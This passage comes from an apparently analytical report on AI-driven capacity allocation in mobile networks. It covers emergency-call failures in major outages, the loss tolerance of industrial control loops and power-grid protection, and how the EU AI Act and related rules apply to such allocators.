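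Pre-emption no longer helps if the accident itself produces 20 erlangs of emergency calls, because they all have the same priority, and 45% fail, as before. It also cannot help if there are no channels, because every call is then blocked whatever the demand ($B(A,0)=1$). An allocator that switches off the cell leaves the caller with no channels unless another cell is within reach.

| Allocation error | What protects an emergency call | When the protection fails |
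|---|---|---|
| Other users get too much of the cell | Pre-emption | Emergency calls alone fill the cell |
| The cell admits too many connection attempts | Limits that exempt emergency calls | The first bursts are already colliding |
| A responder slice's share is too small | Its guaranteed minimum, and pre-emption | The allocator can lower the minimum or change the priorities |
| The allocator switches off a cell | A neighbouring cell or a rival network | Neither reaches the caller |
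| Calls go to a closed gateway | Another gateway or a rival network | The phone does not switch, or the caller hangs up first |

### Three outages

Three large outages show what happens when these protections run out.

| | Optus, September 2025 | AT&T, February 2024 | T-Mobile US, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers closed a gateway without diverting its traffic | An employee installed misconfigured equipment | A fibre link failed, and a routing error and a software flaw made it worse |
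| Length | About 14 hours | At least 12 hours | Just over 12 hours |
| Failed emergency calls | 455 of 605 | More than 25,000 | At least 23,621 |
| Deaths | Two linked to the outage, according to Optus | None mentioned in the regulator's account of the effects | No reports of physical harm reached the regulator |

The Optus figures come from The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*, which notes that coroners were still investigating in September 2026. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that Optus later said police had reduced the number to two. Of the three outages, the one with the fewest failed calls is the only one linked to deaths. The number of failed calls is therefore a poor guide to an outage's harm, which depends on who was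 calling and why.

### Phones that stay on a network that cannot carry the call

The Optus failure began with a routine firewall upgrade in South Australia, according to an account of Kerry Schott's independent review for Optus published by TelSoc, an Australian telecoms society. Shortly after midnight on 18 September, Optus's contractor Nokia closed a gateway, and nobody diverted its traffic. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then re-registered through other gateways. Emergency calls were different because each one needed a new registration attempt. Of the 605 emergency callers, 84 found another path within Optus and 66 connected to a rival network.

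The remaining callers had working phones, and rival networks could have taken many of their calls. Whether a phone switched depended on its software and on a network timer that controls how long the phone keeps trying a call before it looks for an alternative. Other Australian operators set this timer to between 150 and 600 seconds. Optus had shortened its timer to 10 seconds because some Google Pixel phones could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. The review found this to be the most significant technical difference between Optus and the others, and the short timer appears to have made other phones less likely to camp on to a rival network.

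In laboratory tests with the 10-second setting, some Apple phones tried a second network address and often succeeded. Others searched for a 3G network, which Australia had already shut down, and then took 40 to 60 seconds to reach a rival network or never reached one. In iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*, Schott says that people in an emergency are "unlikely to hang on for this length of time" when they hear only silence. Optus has since returned the timer to 600 seconds. The Australian regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call duties.

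AT&T's customers had the same problem nationwide. When a phone cannot register with its network, it enters SOS mode, in which it can usually still call 911. *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage* (2024), a report by the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, found that phones in this mode could reach 911 if they attached to another carrier's mast, but not if they attached to one of AT&T's.

One remedy, which Australian officials call tower wilting, is to stop a mast transmitting when it cannot connect emergency calls, so that phones search for another network. The Department of Infrastructure's *Opening Statement* describes a duty on operators, in force since 1 November 2025, intended to let other networks carry emergency calls during an outage. Wilting suits a mast that has lost its connection to the core network. It is harder to apply to a failure like Optus's, where the masts still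 carried ordinary calls and switching them off would have cut those off too.

A phone may fail to switch to another network even when its own mast has stopped transmitting. The Department of Infrastructure reports that some older Samsung phones may fail to reach Triple Zero through Vodafone's network when the Telstra and Optus networks are both unavailable. About 49,000 of these phones could not take a software fix, so operators had to block them. An allocator could switch off a cell, reasonably assuming that a rival network would carry any emergency calls, and still strand a caller whose phone could not switch, a risk that the cell's load figures would not show.

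### Responders' own traffic

Ambulance, fire and police crews also need the network after a call arrives, for dispatch messages, maps, patient data and video. In the United States, many use FirstNet, a public-safety network that AT&T built and runs under contract. FirstNet serves more than 23,000 agencies and organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage*.

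A paramedic's tablet connects in much the same stages as an emergency call. It finds an AT&T cell, which may use Band 14, a block of spectrum set aside for public safety. The standards reserve special access classes for emergency services, so limits on public access need not apply to the tablet. Priority and pre-emption then secure radio capacity, and dedicated core equipment handles the connection before the data reach the agency's own systems. An allocator can help by raising the responders' guaranteed minimum before a crowd gathers. If it trims an idle responder slice just before an accident, pre-emption can take the capacity back from other users, as long as the cell and the core are working.

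FirstNet lost service in the AT&T outage despite these arrangements, because the fault disconnected its devices along with everyone else's. According to the FCC, the loss lasted from 2:45 to 5:00 a.m. Wireless Priority Service, a separate federal scheme that gives authorised users priority on ordinary networks, was unavailable to any phone that could not register. The volume of Wireless Priority Service calls on AT&T's network fell to less than two thirds of normal.

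Priority was more useful during the recovery, when AT&T restored FirstNet several hours before service for ordinary customers. But AT&T did not begin to notify FirstNet customers until 5:53, almost an hour after it had restored their infrastructure. The Department of Commerce OIG's *Management Alert* (2024) concluded that the outage and the poor communication afterwards endangered public safety. Prompt notice offers some protection because a crew that knows its network is down can at least fall back on radios.

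Responders can also compete with one another. Strassner (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Rulebook*, imagines a motorway pile-up in which paramedics, firefighters, a medical helicopter and dispatchers each have a top-priority slice, and all four slices need the same congested band. A fixed priority table cannot resolve the conflict because all four have the same priority. The software first proposes giving the paramedics 20 MHz of extra spectrum, which would leave the other three slices in trouble. It finally moves the helicopter's data to a quieter band, sends the dispatch traffic over FirstNet under a mutual-aid agreement, and gives the freed capacity to the paramedics and firefighters.

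The story promotes a design from ATIS, a North American standards organisation, and contains no test results, but it does identify a real advantage of a capable allocator. Pre-emption can only take capacity from someone else, whereas an allocator that monitors several bands and networks may find capacity that nobody is using. Any comparison between AI allocators and fixed rules has to include that benefit.

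### How a small fault becomes a long outage

The T-Mobile outage comes closest to an allocation error, because it involved the choice of routes. According to tlp.law, while installing routers in the south-east of its network, the company wrongly set the weights that routers use to choose among paths. A leased fibre link then failed, a common event that networks have spare paths to handle. In NANOG's *FCC Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Comment*, T-Mobile explains that its spare paths did not handle the failure and that the overload spread from the south-east across the core systems that carry voice calls.

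A software flaw that had gone unnoticed for months made matters worse by interfering with calls, according to the regulator's summary in *FCC* (Donelan, 2020). The engineers also disabled a link and then could not restore it remotely because their management tools depended on the same paths, according to the findings quoted in *Re* (Berisha, 2020). A plan to reverse a bad allocation is of little use if the command has to travel through the capacity that the allocation removed.

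FCC (2020) estimates that at least 41% of all calls that tried to use T-Mobile's network failed during the outage. Fierce Network reports that the FCC received no comments describing physical harm as a direct result, but this does not show that nobody was harmed. The count of 23,621 failed 911 calls excludes calls that connected with missing information. A similar number arrived without location data and roughly 20,000 without call-back information, according to Engadget's *T-Mobile will pay $19.5 million settlement for 12-hour 911 outage*.

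In AT&T's case, an automatic safeguard turned a local error into a national one. An employee added the misconfigured equipment at 2:42 a.m. Three minutes later, the network entered "protect mode", which cut off callers by disconnecting every device to stop the error from spreading. Removing the faulty equipment took nearly two hours, but full recovery took at least twelve because so many phones tried to register again that they overwhelmed the registration systems. More than 125 million devices lost service.

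According to iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court*, an earlier Optus outage, in November 2023, also began with a safety preset, this time in the company's routers. Optus first told the Senate that 229 emergency calls had failed, but later corrected the figure to at least 2,697, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. When an operator undercounts failed emergency calls by a factor of about twelve, neither an allocator nor its certifier can rely on the operator's figures to measure success.

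### What carries over to AI allocators

AI did not cause any of these outages. People made faulty changes, equipment failed, and conventional software spread the damage. But an error such as closing a gateway affects callers in the same way whether an engineer or an AI agent makes it. The outages do not show how often an AI allocator would make such an error, or whether it would make fewer than people do.

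The AT&T and Optus outages show how weak the checks on changes can be. An AT&T employee bypassed the required peer review. Optus's change passed three peer reviews, but no reviewer noticed that the procedure lacked a step to divert traffic. Nokia had classed the work as having "no impact", so it did not get a deeper engineering review either. Deutsche Telekom requires human approval for critical changes, a rule that depends on the same kind of classification. An AI allocator that makes thousands of changes would rely on that classification far more often than engineers do.

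Most of those changes would put far fewer people at risk than a closed gateway. The effect of wrongly disabling a cell would be closer in scale to that of a fault at a single Optus mast in Dapto, south of Sydney, ten days after the large outage. Davis (2025), in *Optus updates*, reports that the fault affected calls, including emergency calls, for more than nine hours in an area of 4,500 people.

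Errors of that size are hard to see in a network's overall figures, as was the larger Optus failure. Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total. Triple Zero received 14.6 million calls in 2025, or about 23,000 in an average 14 hours, so the 455 lost calls were about 2% of the normal volume. Telstra, which receives the calls, saw no unusual pattern either, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Checks after the change showed call failures rising, but staff missed the increase. Five customers reported the problem to Optus, which tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m.

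An allocator that received only the national total would also have missed the failure. To detect it, the allocator would have needed the completion rate for emergency calls in each region, separate from ordinary voice calls, which had recovered within moments. A certifier can check whether an allocator receives this measurement without knowing how it makes decisions.

Test calls can also succeed while real emergency calls fail. In July 2026, maintenance on Telstra's timing equipment reset a device's date to 2006, which made security certificates fail across the network (techpartner.news, *Telstra CEO points to undocumented software change for outage in Senate testimony*). Telstra's chief executive said that staff made successful test calls to Triple Zero (*Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*). The company later found that 604 emergency calls had failed (The Southern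 Wire, *Telstra admits accountability for national outage during Senate inquiry*, 2026). It completed welfare checks for all 604 and was not aware of any life-threatening outcomes.

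## What happens to industrial control when the network fails it?

A caller can redial if the line goes silent, but a machine that takes its commands over a mobile network may have only a few milliseconds before a missing message affects what it does. In most factories the machine then stops, which costs money but hurts nobody. For some processes, such as protecting a power line or driving a lorry remotely, stopping can itself be dangerous.

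### A control loop with a radio link in it

An industrial control loop works much like the network's own control loop. Sensors measure the process, a controller compares the measurements with a target, and actuators such as motors or valves apply the correction. In a printing machine, the controller sends every drive a new set point in each cycle, and sensors send back the actual positions. In a port, a crane driver's panel sends movement commands and receives the crane's status. In a power grid, the devices protecting a line exchange current measurements from its two ends.

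Cables carry most of this traffic today. Radio lets the machines move and lets a factory rearrange its production lines without rewiring them. *5G for Control Applications in Vertical Domains* (Bahr, 2019) names industrial and energy automation as the main fields, and gives the example of machines at successive production steps sharing information in real time. Bahr, of Siemens, was rapporteur for 3GPP's work on the subject. The resulting requirements appear in *5G; Service requirements for cyber-physical control applications in vertical domains* (ETSI, 2024). ETSI is the European standards body that publishes 3GPP's specifications.

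The requirements are defined mainly by four quantities. Cycle time is the time between messages in a control loop. Latency is the delay from one end of the network to the other. Survival time is how long the application can keep running after an expected message fails to arrive. Availability is the share of time the communication service works, and an interruption counts against it only once the survival time has run out.

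| Use | Time between messages | Longest delay | Survival time | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion control in a machine tool or printing press | 0.5 to 2 ms | Under one interval | One interval | 99.999% to 99.999999% |
| Emergency stop on a portable panel | 8 ms | 8 ms | 16 ms | 99.999999% |
| Remote control of a crane or pump | Under 12 ms | Under one interval | 12 ms | 99.9999% to 99.999999% |
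| Closed-loop control in a process plant, such as a chemical works | 10 ms or more | Under one interval | None | 99.9999% to 99.999999% |
| Comparing currents at the two ends of a power line | At most 1 or 2 ms | 5, 10 or 15 ms | One interval | Above 99.999% |
| Monitoring sensors | 0.1 to 60 s | 100 ms | Three intervals | 99.99% |

These are design targets for 5G, not measurements of what a factory or grid operator gets from it. Over a year, 99.9999% allows about 32 seconds of interruption and 99.999999% about a third of a second.

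The amounts of data are small. A drive that receives 50 bytes every half millisecond needs 0.8 megabits per second, less than a video call. But half a millisecond is also the length of one scheduling slot in the 5G channel described earlier. So in the fastest loops, if the scheduler gives a slot to the wrong user, the message will arrive late.

Where a machine's controller is located also affects how much the machine depends on the network. The driverless vehicles that move goods around factories carry their control systems on board today. ETSI expects operators to move fleet control to nearby computers, which would make the control loop depend on a radio link.

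In *Agentic AI Empowered Intent-Based Networking for 6G*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test language-model agents that turn an operator's written request into a slice configuration. The design groups industrial automation with other services that need a delay below 10 milliseconds and reliability above 99.999%. A slice that only just met that delay limit would be at least five times too slow for motion control. Jiang and colleagues also found that small wording changes in the agents' instructions systematically biased their choices, and that the effects compounded across deployment scenarios.

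### Why a missing message matters

For a control loop, a late message is as bad as a lost one, because the cycle it was meant for has already passed. An early message can also be an error. ETSI gives the example of a machine that sticks a label on a moving object as soon as a message arrives. On a belt moving at 2 metres per second, a message that arrives 5 milliseconds early puts the label a centimetre out of place.

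A simple model shows how errors build up when messages go missing. Let $x_k$ be the distance between a process and its target in cycle $k$:

$$x_{k+1}=a\,x_k+u_k+w_k$$

Here $a$ is the factor by which an uncorrected error grows in one cycle, $u_k$ is the correction and $w_k$ is a random disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$. When a message arrives, the controller cancels the old error completely ($u_k=-a\,x_k$), and only the new disturbance remains. When a message fails to arrive, there is no correction and the old error grows by the factor $a$. If each message has the same independent chance $p$ of going missing, the long-run variance $V$ satisfies $V=p\,a^2V+\sigma^2$, which gives

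$$V=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-p\,a^2}$$

With $a=1.2$, an uncorrected error grows by 20% per cycle. The error's variance is 1.8 times that of the disturbance at 30% loss and 7.4 times at 60%. At loss rates of about 69% ($1/a^2$) or more, the variance grows without limit.

The threshold comes from long runs of losses. Each additional loss in a run multiplies the squared error by $a^2$, here 1.44, but the longer run is only $p$ times as likely. Below the threshold, long runs become rare faster than their errors grow. Above it, the rare long runs dominate the average, even though the process behaves well most of the time.

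A process that settles down by itself has $a$ below 1 and never reaches such a threshold. For a process that drifts away, the loss rate it can tolerate depends strongly on the cycle time. If the controller in the example sends messages half as often, the error grows by 44% between them, and the critical loss rate falls from 69% to 48%. An allocator that saves capacity by cutting the number of messages in a slice therefore reduces the share of the remaining messages that the process can tolerate losing.

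*Feedback control utilizing packet dropping network links* (Hadjicostis and Touri, 2002) analysed an early, single-variable version of this problem. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) proved that a threshold exists for the related problem of estimating a process from sensor readings that sometimes go missing. With one variable, the critical arrival rate is $1-1/a^2$, the same threshold as above. In the paper's example, errors grew by a factor of 1.25 per cycle, so at least 36% of the readings had to arrive. In a simulation, the estimate remained stable with 40% arriving, but the error grew dramatically with 30%.

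A companion paper by Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, *Time Varying Optimal Control with Packet Losses*, extended the result from estimation to control. Below the critical arrival rate, no controller can stabilise the process. When several quantities interact, the fastest-growing one sets an upper limit on the tolerable loss, but the true threshold can be lower. Park and Sahai proved in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* that taking measurements at slightly random intervals almost surely makes the threshold equal to that limit.

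The damage also depends on what an actuator does when its command is missing. It can apply no input, as in the model above, or repeat the last command. *To hold or to zero* (2009) compares the two and shows that neither is always better. The better choice depends on the loss rate and on how the designer weighs errors against control effort. The same loss rate can therefore be harmless in one plant and serious in another, and the network's own measurements are not enough to tell which.

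### Stopping when messages stop

In real factories, safety systems halt the machines long before loss reaches 69%. The engineers who design these systems treat everything between two safety devices as a "black channel" that may lose, delay or corrupt any message. They put the checks in the devices at each end rather than trying to prove that the network is reliable. The international standard IEC 61784-3 sets out rules for this kind of safety communication, and PROFIsafe, a protocol common in factory automation, applies the principle.

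| What can go wrong | How the receiving device detects it |
|---|---|
| A message arrives damaged | A checksum over the safety data |
| A message arrives twice, out of order or from nowhere | A running number |
| A message is missing or late | A timer that each valid message restarts |
| A message comes from the wrong device or reaches the wrong one | A code for that pair of devices |

If a check fails, the device goes to a safe state, for example by cutting power to a press. ETSI describes how a communication failure leads there:

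1. An expected message misses its deadline.
2. The application keeps running for its survival time, which the designer can also express as a number of successive missing messages.
3. If no valid message arrives in that time, the application treats the service as unavailable. It will usually take a protective step such as an emergency shutdown.
4. When the network recovers, the machine may stay in its safe state. Someone may have to check it and restart it.

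A machine has to stop when messages from its emergency-stop panel stop arriving. If the panel sent a message only when a worker pressed the button, a failed link would go unnoticed until somebody needed it. The panel in ETSI's requirements therefore sends a message every 8 milliseconds, even when nobody touches it. Most panels with safety functions still have a cable because those functions are so critical.

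The black channel greatly limits the harm an AI allocator can do. A bad allocation can stop the machine, but it cannot keep the machine running in a dangerous state if the safety devices work as designed. A certifier can therefore judge the safety of that part of the system without any evidence about the allocator's decisions or reasoning. Functional-safety standards apply instead to the devices at the two ends.

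The timeout adds to the machine's reaction time, so designers must keep it short. ETSI's requirements cover mobile robots that travel at up to 50 km/h. At that speed, a robot with a 30-millisecond timeout travels about 40 centimetres before it begins to brake, and one with a 500-millisecond timeout travels about 7 metres. A factory with an unreliable network therefore cannot simply lengthen the timeout to avoid stops, and frequent stops may tempt staff to bypass the safety function.

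### How often the machines stop

A machine with a 10-millisecond cycle runs 360,000 cycles an hour. Suppose it stops after three lost messages in a row, and losses are independent. If 0.1% of messages are lost, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion, and the machine stops about once every 2,800 hours. If the loss rate rises tenfold to 1%, the chance is one in a million, and the machine stops about once every 2.8 hours, a thousand times as often.

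At 1% loss, the service in this example is still available 99.9999% of the time, which matches several of the targets listed above. But if each restart takes ten minutes, the factory loses almost 6% of its production time. The availability figure includes only the milliseconds of lost communication, not the restart. ETSI also sets a target of about ten years for the average time between failures in motion control. To run that long between stops, the machine in the example would need a loss rate of about 0.03%.

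All of these figures assume that losses are independent, but radio losses tend to come in bursts. A metal crane blocks the signal for a moment, or a neighbouring cell interferes. A common model, which *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* (2014) uses, has two states: in one, messages arrive, and in the other they do not. A failure rate gives the chance of moving from the first to the second, and a recovery rate the chance of moving back. If $L$ is the overall share of messages lost and $r$ is the chance that one loss follows another, then the chance of a stop in any cycle is

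$$L\,(1-r)\,r^2$$

The first two factors give the rate at which bursts begin, and $r^2$ is the chance that a burst reaches three messages.

| Messages lost overall | Chance that the next is lost too | Running time between stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% (independent) | 2,800 hours |
| 1% | 1% (independent) | 2.8 hours |
| 0.1% | 10% | 19 minutes |
| 0.1% | 50% | 80 seconds |

Bursts can reduce the number of stops. If all of an hour's losses at 0.1% fell into a single gap of 3.6 seconds, the machine would stop once in that hour. An average loss rate of 0.1% is consistent with anything from a stop every minute or so to one every few months.

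Bursts of losses undermine availability figures in the same way. In an example from ETSI, a network that delivers 99.9% of messages can offer 99.9999% availability to an application that survives one missing message, because two losses in a row are so rare. This assumes that losses are independent, which ETSI warns is often unrealistic. If half of all losses were immediately followed by another, availability would be 99.95%, or more than four hours of interruption a year instead of half a minute.

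The stability threshold also changes. In the earlier model with $a=1.2$, the variance stays finite only if $r\,a^2$ is below 1, so $r$ must be below 69%, whatever the overall loss rate. By this measure, a network that loses 1% of messages in bursts averaging more than 3.3 messages can be worse than one that loses 60% independently.

### What an allocator adds to the problem

An allocator can create bursts itself, because a bad decision stays in force until the next one. If the application that sets slice shares works from reports every 100 milliseconds, as in the earlier example, one share that is too small can affect ten successive cycles of a 10-millisecond loop, and the machine stops after the third. The report that shows the mistake arrives after the machine has stopped, so the allocator has to get the decision right in advance or work within a capacity guarantee that it cannot break.

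Even then, the usual measurements may not show the mistake, because the three lost messages that stop the machine would be only 0.01% of the messages in a five-minute average like the one in the vehicle-slicing experiment.

Limits built into the allocator can also allow long runs of missed deadlines. *Agentic Quantum Deep Reinforcement Learning for RAN Slicing* (Bao, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) simulates an allocator that divides resource blocks between a low-latency slice and a broadband one. Its formal reliability limit caps the long-run average share of low-latency users whose data has waited past its deadline. An allocator could meet this cap whether missed deadlines are scattered over the day or occur in runs long enough to stop machines. The simulated allocator has a safety fallback to reduce missed deadlines, which may shorten such runs, but the cap does not require it to. A certifier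 of an industrial slice would learn more from a count of the runs that last longer than the survival time, though that count would be evidence only about the allocator's decisions.

A common remedy for lost messages is to send each one more than once. In one of ETSI's examples, several robots carry a fragile workpiece together and must receive every update, sent at intervals of a little over 5 milliseconds. Sending each update twice means one copy can be lost safely, and sending it three times means two can. This uses more capacity, and it helps less when losses come in bursts long enough to affect every copy.

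A second route through the network has a similar weakness. If two routes each lose 0.1% of messages independently, both fail together once in a million messages. If the backup fails in 10% of the cases when the main route does, they fail together once in 10,000. Izadimoein, Dharmawansa and colleagues (2026), in *Copula-Based Dependence Modeling for Resilient 6G Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, express the risk as

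$$\Pr(\text{backup fails}\mid\text{main fails})=\Pr(\text{backup fails})+\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much more often the backup fails when the main route already has. Links that both routes share increase it, and so can radio conditions around a common node. Izadimoein and colleagues show in numerical examples that the route with the fewest failures of its own can be the worse backup. An allocator that ranks routes by their individual loss rates could therefore choose a backup that fails just when the machine needs it.

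### Processes with no easy safe state

Unlike a robot arm, a power line cannot simply stop while the network recovers. One way to protect a line is current differential protection, which compares the current entering the line with the current leaving it. In a healthy line, the two should match. A device called a relay at each end measures the current 600 to 3,000 times a second and sends the samples to the other relay. If the two values differ too much, the relays open circuit breakers to isolate the line.

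If the samples stop arriving, a relay can either disconnect a line that may be healthy, cutting off customers, or leave the line connected without being able to compare its two ends. Grid engineers usually provide a backup that uses only local measurements, but it may be slower or disconnect a larger area. ETSI's requirements allow for one lost frame.

The relays can also go wrong when every message arrives on time. Those without a shared clock often line up their samples by measuring the round trip and halving it. Suppose messages take 4 milliseconds in one direction and 6 in the other. Both are within a 10-millisecond limit, but the relays assume 5 each way, so their samples are 1 millisecond out of step. On a healthy line, the apparent difference between the two currents, as a share of the line current, is

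$$2\sin(\pi f\delta)$$

where $f$ is the grid frequency and $\delta$ the timing error. At 50 hertz and 1 millisecond, that is 31%. Depending on its settings, a relay could treat this as a fault and disconnect the line. An allocator could cause the error by favouring one end's cell over the other's while meeting every limit on delay. A shared clock avoids the problem, and a 5G network can distribute one.

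Grid traffic can also mislead an allocator that has learned from ordinary days. Some grids have controllers along their overhead lines that find a fault, isolate it and restore power to the other sections, typically in about half a second. According to ETSI, each controller needs about 1 kilobit per second in normal operation and 1.5 megabits per second during a fault, 1,500 times as much. Several or all of them send at almost the same moment, so with 20 controllers the total could jump from 20 kilobits to 30 megabits per second. Each message has to arrive within 5 milliseconds.

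This slice looks idle for months, so an allocator trained to use spectrum efficiently will tend to reduce the capacity reserved for it. When a fault occurs, the allocator cannot restore that capacity before the first messages are late, because the loop that sets slice shares takes at least 10 milliseconds. Comparing the allocator's forecast of the slice's peak demand with the grid operator's figure would reveal the error, but a test on normal traffic would not.

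A failure in the grid or the mobile network can also disable the other, since masts need electricity and the grid operator may need the masts to restore power. ETSI requires 5G systems to let mobile operators work out which areas can keep running without mains power, and for how long. A grid operator can tell mobile operators where and when it expects power to return. An allocator without this information might drain the batteries of a mast that the grid repair depends on.

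A remotely driven vehicle sends video to a distant driver, who sends back steering and braking commands. If the link fails in a fenced yard, the vehicle can simply stop. On a motorway, a lorry at 80 km/h travels nearly 7 metres in 0.3 seconds, and stopping in its lane may cause a collision. It needs enough automation on board to reach a safer place without the driver, or enough warning to slow down before the link fails. An allocator that accurately predicts a loss of coverage could provide that warning. If it wrongly predicts that the next mast will be working, the lorry keeps its speed until the commands stop.

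## What do today's laws and certificates require?

Suppose a European mobile operator buys an AI allocator that adjusts three network slices once a minute: one for the public, one for ambulance crews and one for a factory. It can also switch off cells to save energy. No engineer approves its changes in advance. Laws and standards on AI, emergency calls and machine safety could apply to this allocator, but in practice most either exclude it or cover only its results. The most detailed requirements on how an AI system reaches its outputs come from aviation and do not cover networks.

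### Is the allocator a "safety component" in EU law?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system took a particular action. A system can be high-risk because of its role in a product covered by other EU safety laws, such as a lift or a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, the category that most obviously fits a network allocator.

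A component counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the failure test with household gas appliances. Software that makes an appliance burn gas efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only fits heating times around a household's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would mean discomfort or a bigger bill. Some errors by an allocator would likewise cause only inconvenience, such as a stalled video, but others could leave an emergency caller without a network.

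For critical infrastructure, however, the same European Commission draft defines high-risk systems much more narrowly. To qualify, an AI system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft's only qualifying example for digital infrastructure is software that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Systems that optimise a network, adapt it to customers' needs or predict its load are outside the high-risk class, and the allocator does all three.

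Annex III also covers AI that evaluates emergency calls or decides which ambulances, police or fire crews to send first. Under the draft, this category excludes systems that carry emergency-call traffic, even if they affect whether the service is available, on the grounds that they are "not inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes". That is hard to reconcile with the Optus outage, where the harm came from the service being unavailable.

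The draft is stricter about roads. It classes software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. A control system that gives some road users priority over others is also high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. The draft excludes road software that only analyses traffic and does not trigger changes itself. An allocator that changes slice shares on its own seems closer to the software that adjusts the lights than to the analysis tool.

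The electricity examples, however, fit the narrow view. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page, the Commission's online version of the examples, excludes software that forecasts imbalances in a power grid. A malfunction could affect the grid's stability, but the Commission considers the link to harm too indirect.

### Why the exclusion is not secure

Two months after the draft appeared, the EU changed the Act. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency is not a safety component. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one, even if the exclusion would otherwise cover it. An allocator that can switch off the only cell within a caller's reach appears to meet this test. As worded, the change applies to the whole Act, including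 the infrastructure category.

The best argument on the other side comes from Recital 55 in the Act's preamble, which describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A mobile network cannot function without something to allocate its capacity, so on this reading the allocator is part of the network rather than a safety component.

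Under the draft, suppliers should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The backup has to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, so it is unclear whether a rival mobile network would count. A rival network would be weak protection in any case, since few of the emergency callers in the Optus outage reached one.

Even a safety component is high-risk under this category only if a "critical entity" uses it. Member states designate these entities under a separate directive on resilience. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same AI system falls outside the category when any other operator deploys it. An operator does not have to tell its supplier whether it is a critical entity, and can instead write the high-risk requirements into the contract.

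The product route is also unlikely to apply. A base station is radio equipment, which one of the listed product laws covers. The European Commission notes that software supplied separately, even as a remote service, can qualify. But the route applies only if the product needs an outside assessment because of risks to health and safety. Under the July amendment, an assessment required only because of interference or spectrum use does not count.

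Adding a human who approves each change does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Splitting the system into several agents does not either, because the European Commission treats agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It published the draft on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 June, and appears not to have issued a final version by early December. For now an operator can reasonably treat its allocator as outside the high-risk class, though the July amendment makes that position less safe than it would be under the draft alone.

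If the allocator falls outside the Act's listed uses, the Act requires very little of the operator beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI. The supplier would not have to register the system, because registration applies when a supplier claims an exemption for a system that falls within a listed use.

### What the Act would demand of a high-risk allocator

A supplier of a high-risk allocator would have to test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance and state how accurate and robust it is, which provides evidence of its decisions. The technical documentation must also describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and assumptions, and what the system is designed to optimise for. In the vehicle-slicing experiment described earlier, a proper description of the reward would have shown that "delay" meant a five-minute average. But this documentation describes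 the allocator only in general, so it cannot explain why the allocator cut the ambulance slice on a particular evening.

Logs could fill that gap, and the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Suppliers and operators must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act lists what the logs must contain, including the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for critical infrastructure, where logs need only capture events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. The bare log from the signalling-storm scenario would arguably comply, even though it doesn't show that an agent had classified the cell as idle.

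The Act comes closest to requiring evidence of reasoning in its rules on transparency and human oversight. The operator must be able to interpret and override the allocator's output, and to stop the allocator. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", any technical ability to provide information that helps explain the output. Because of that qualification, a supplier whose allocator has no such ability can argue that it has nothing to describe. The Act also sets no method for testing whether an explanation is faithful.

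No outside body would have to check any of this before the allocator entered service. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an independent assessor, known as a notified body. The supplier of an infrastructure system does its own assessment and signs a declaration of conformity, and the authorities can ask for the documents afterwards. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the supplier must report it within two days of learning of it.

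People affected by the system would have few rights to information. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them, but it excludes critical infrastructure. Someone whose emergency call failed could not use Article 86 to find out what the allocator had done. Critical infrastructure is also exempt from the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, and its systems are listed in national registers instead of the EU database.

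The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, covering the supplier's quality management. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the law, so the missing standards will largely determine how much evidence a supplier needs to show that a system is "sufficiently transparent".

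Many allocators could avoid the duties for years after that. Under the European Parliament and Council amendment, a system already on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. One unit sold before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. For a learned allocator, the exemption would depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could affect an emergency service that runs its own network.

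### Duties to carry emergency calls

Emergency-call rules apply to operators whatever software they use. The duties vary a good deal, and the US rule whose usual name includes "certification" has almost nothing to do with an allocator.

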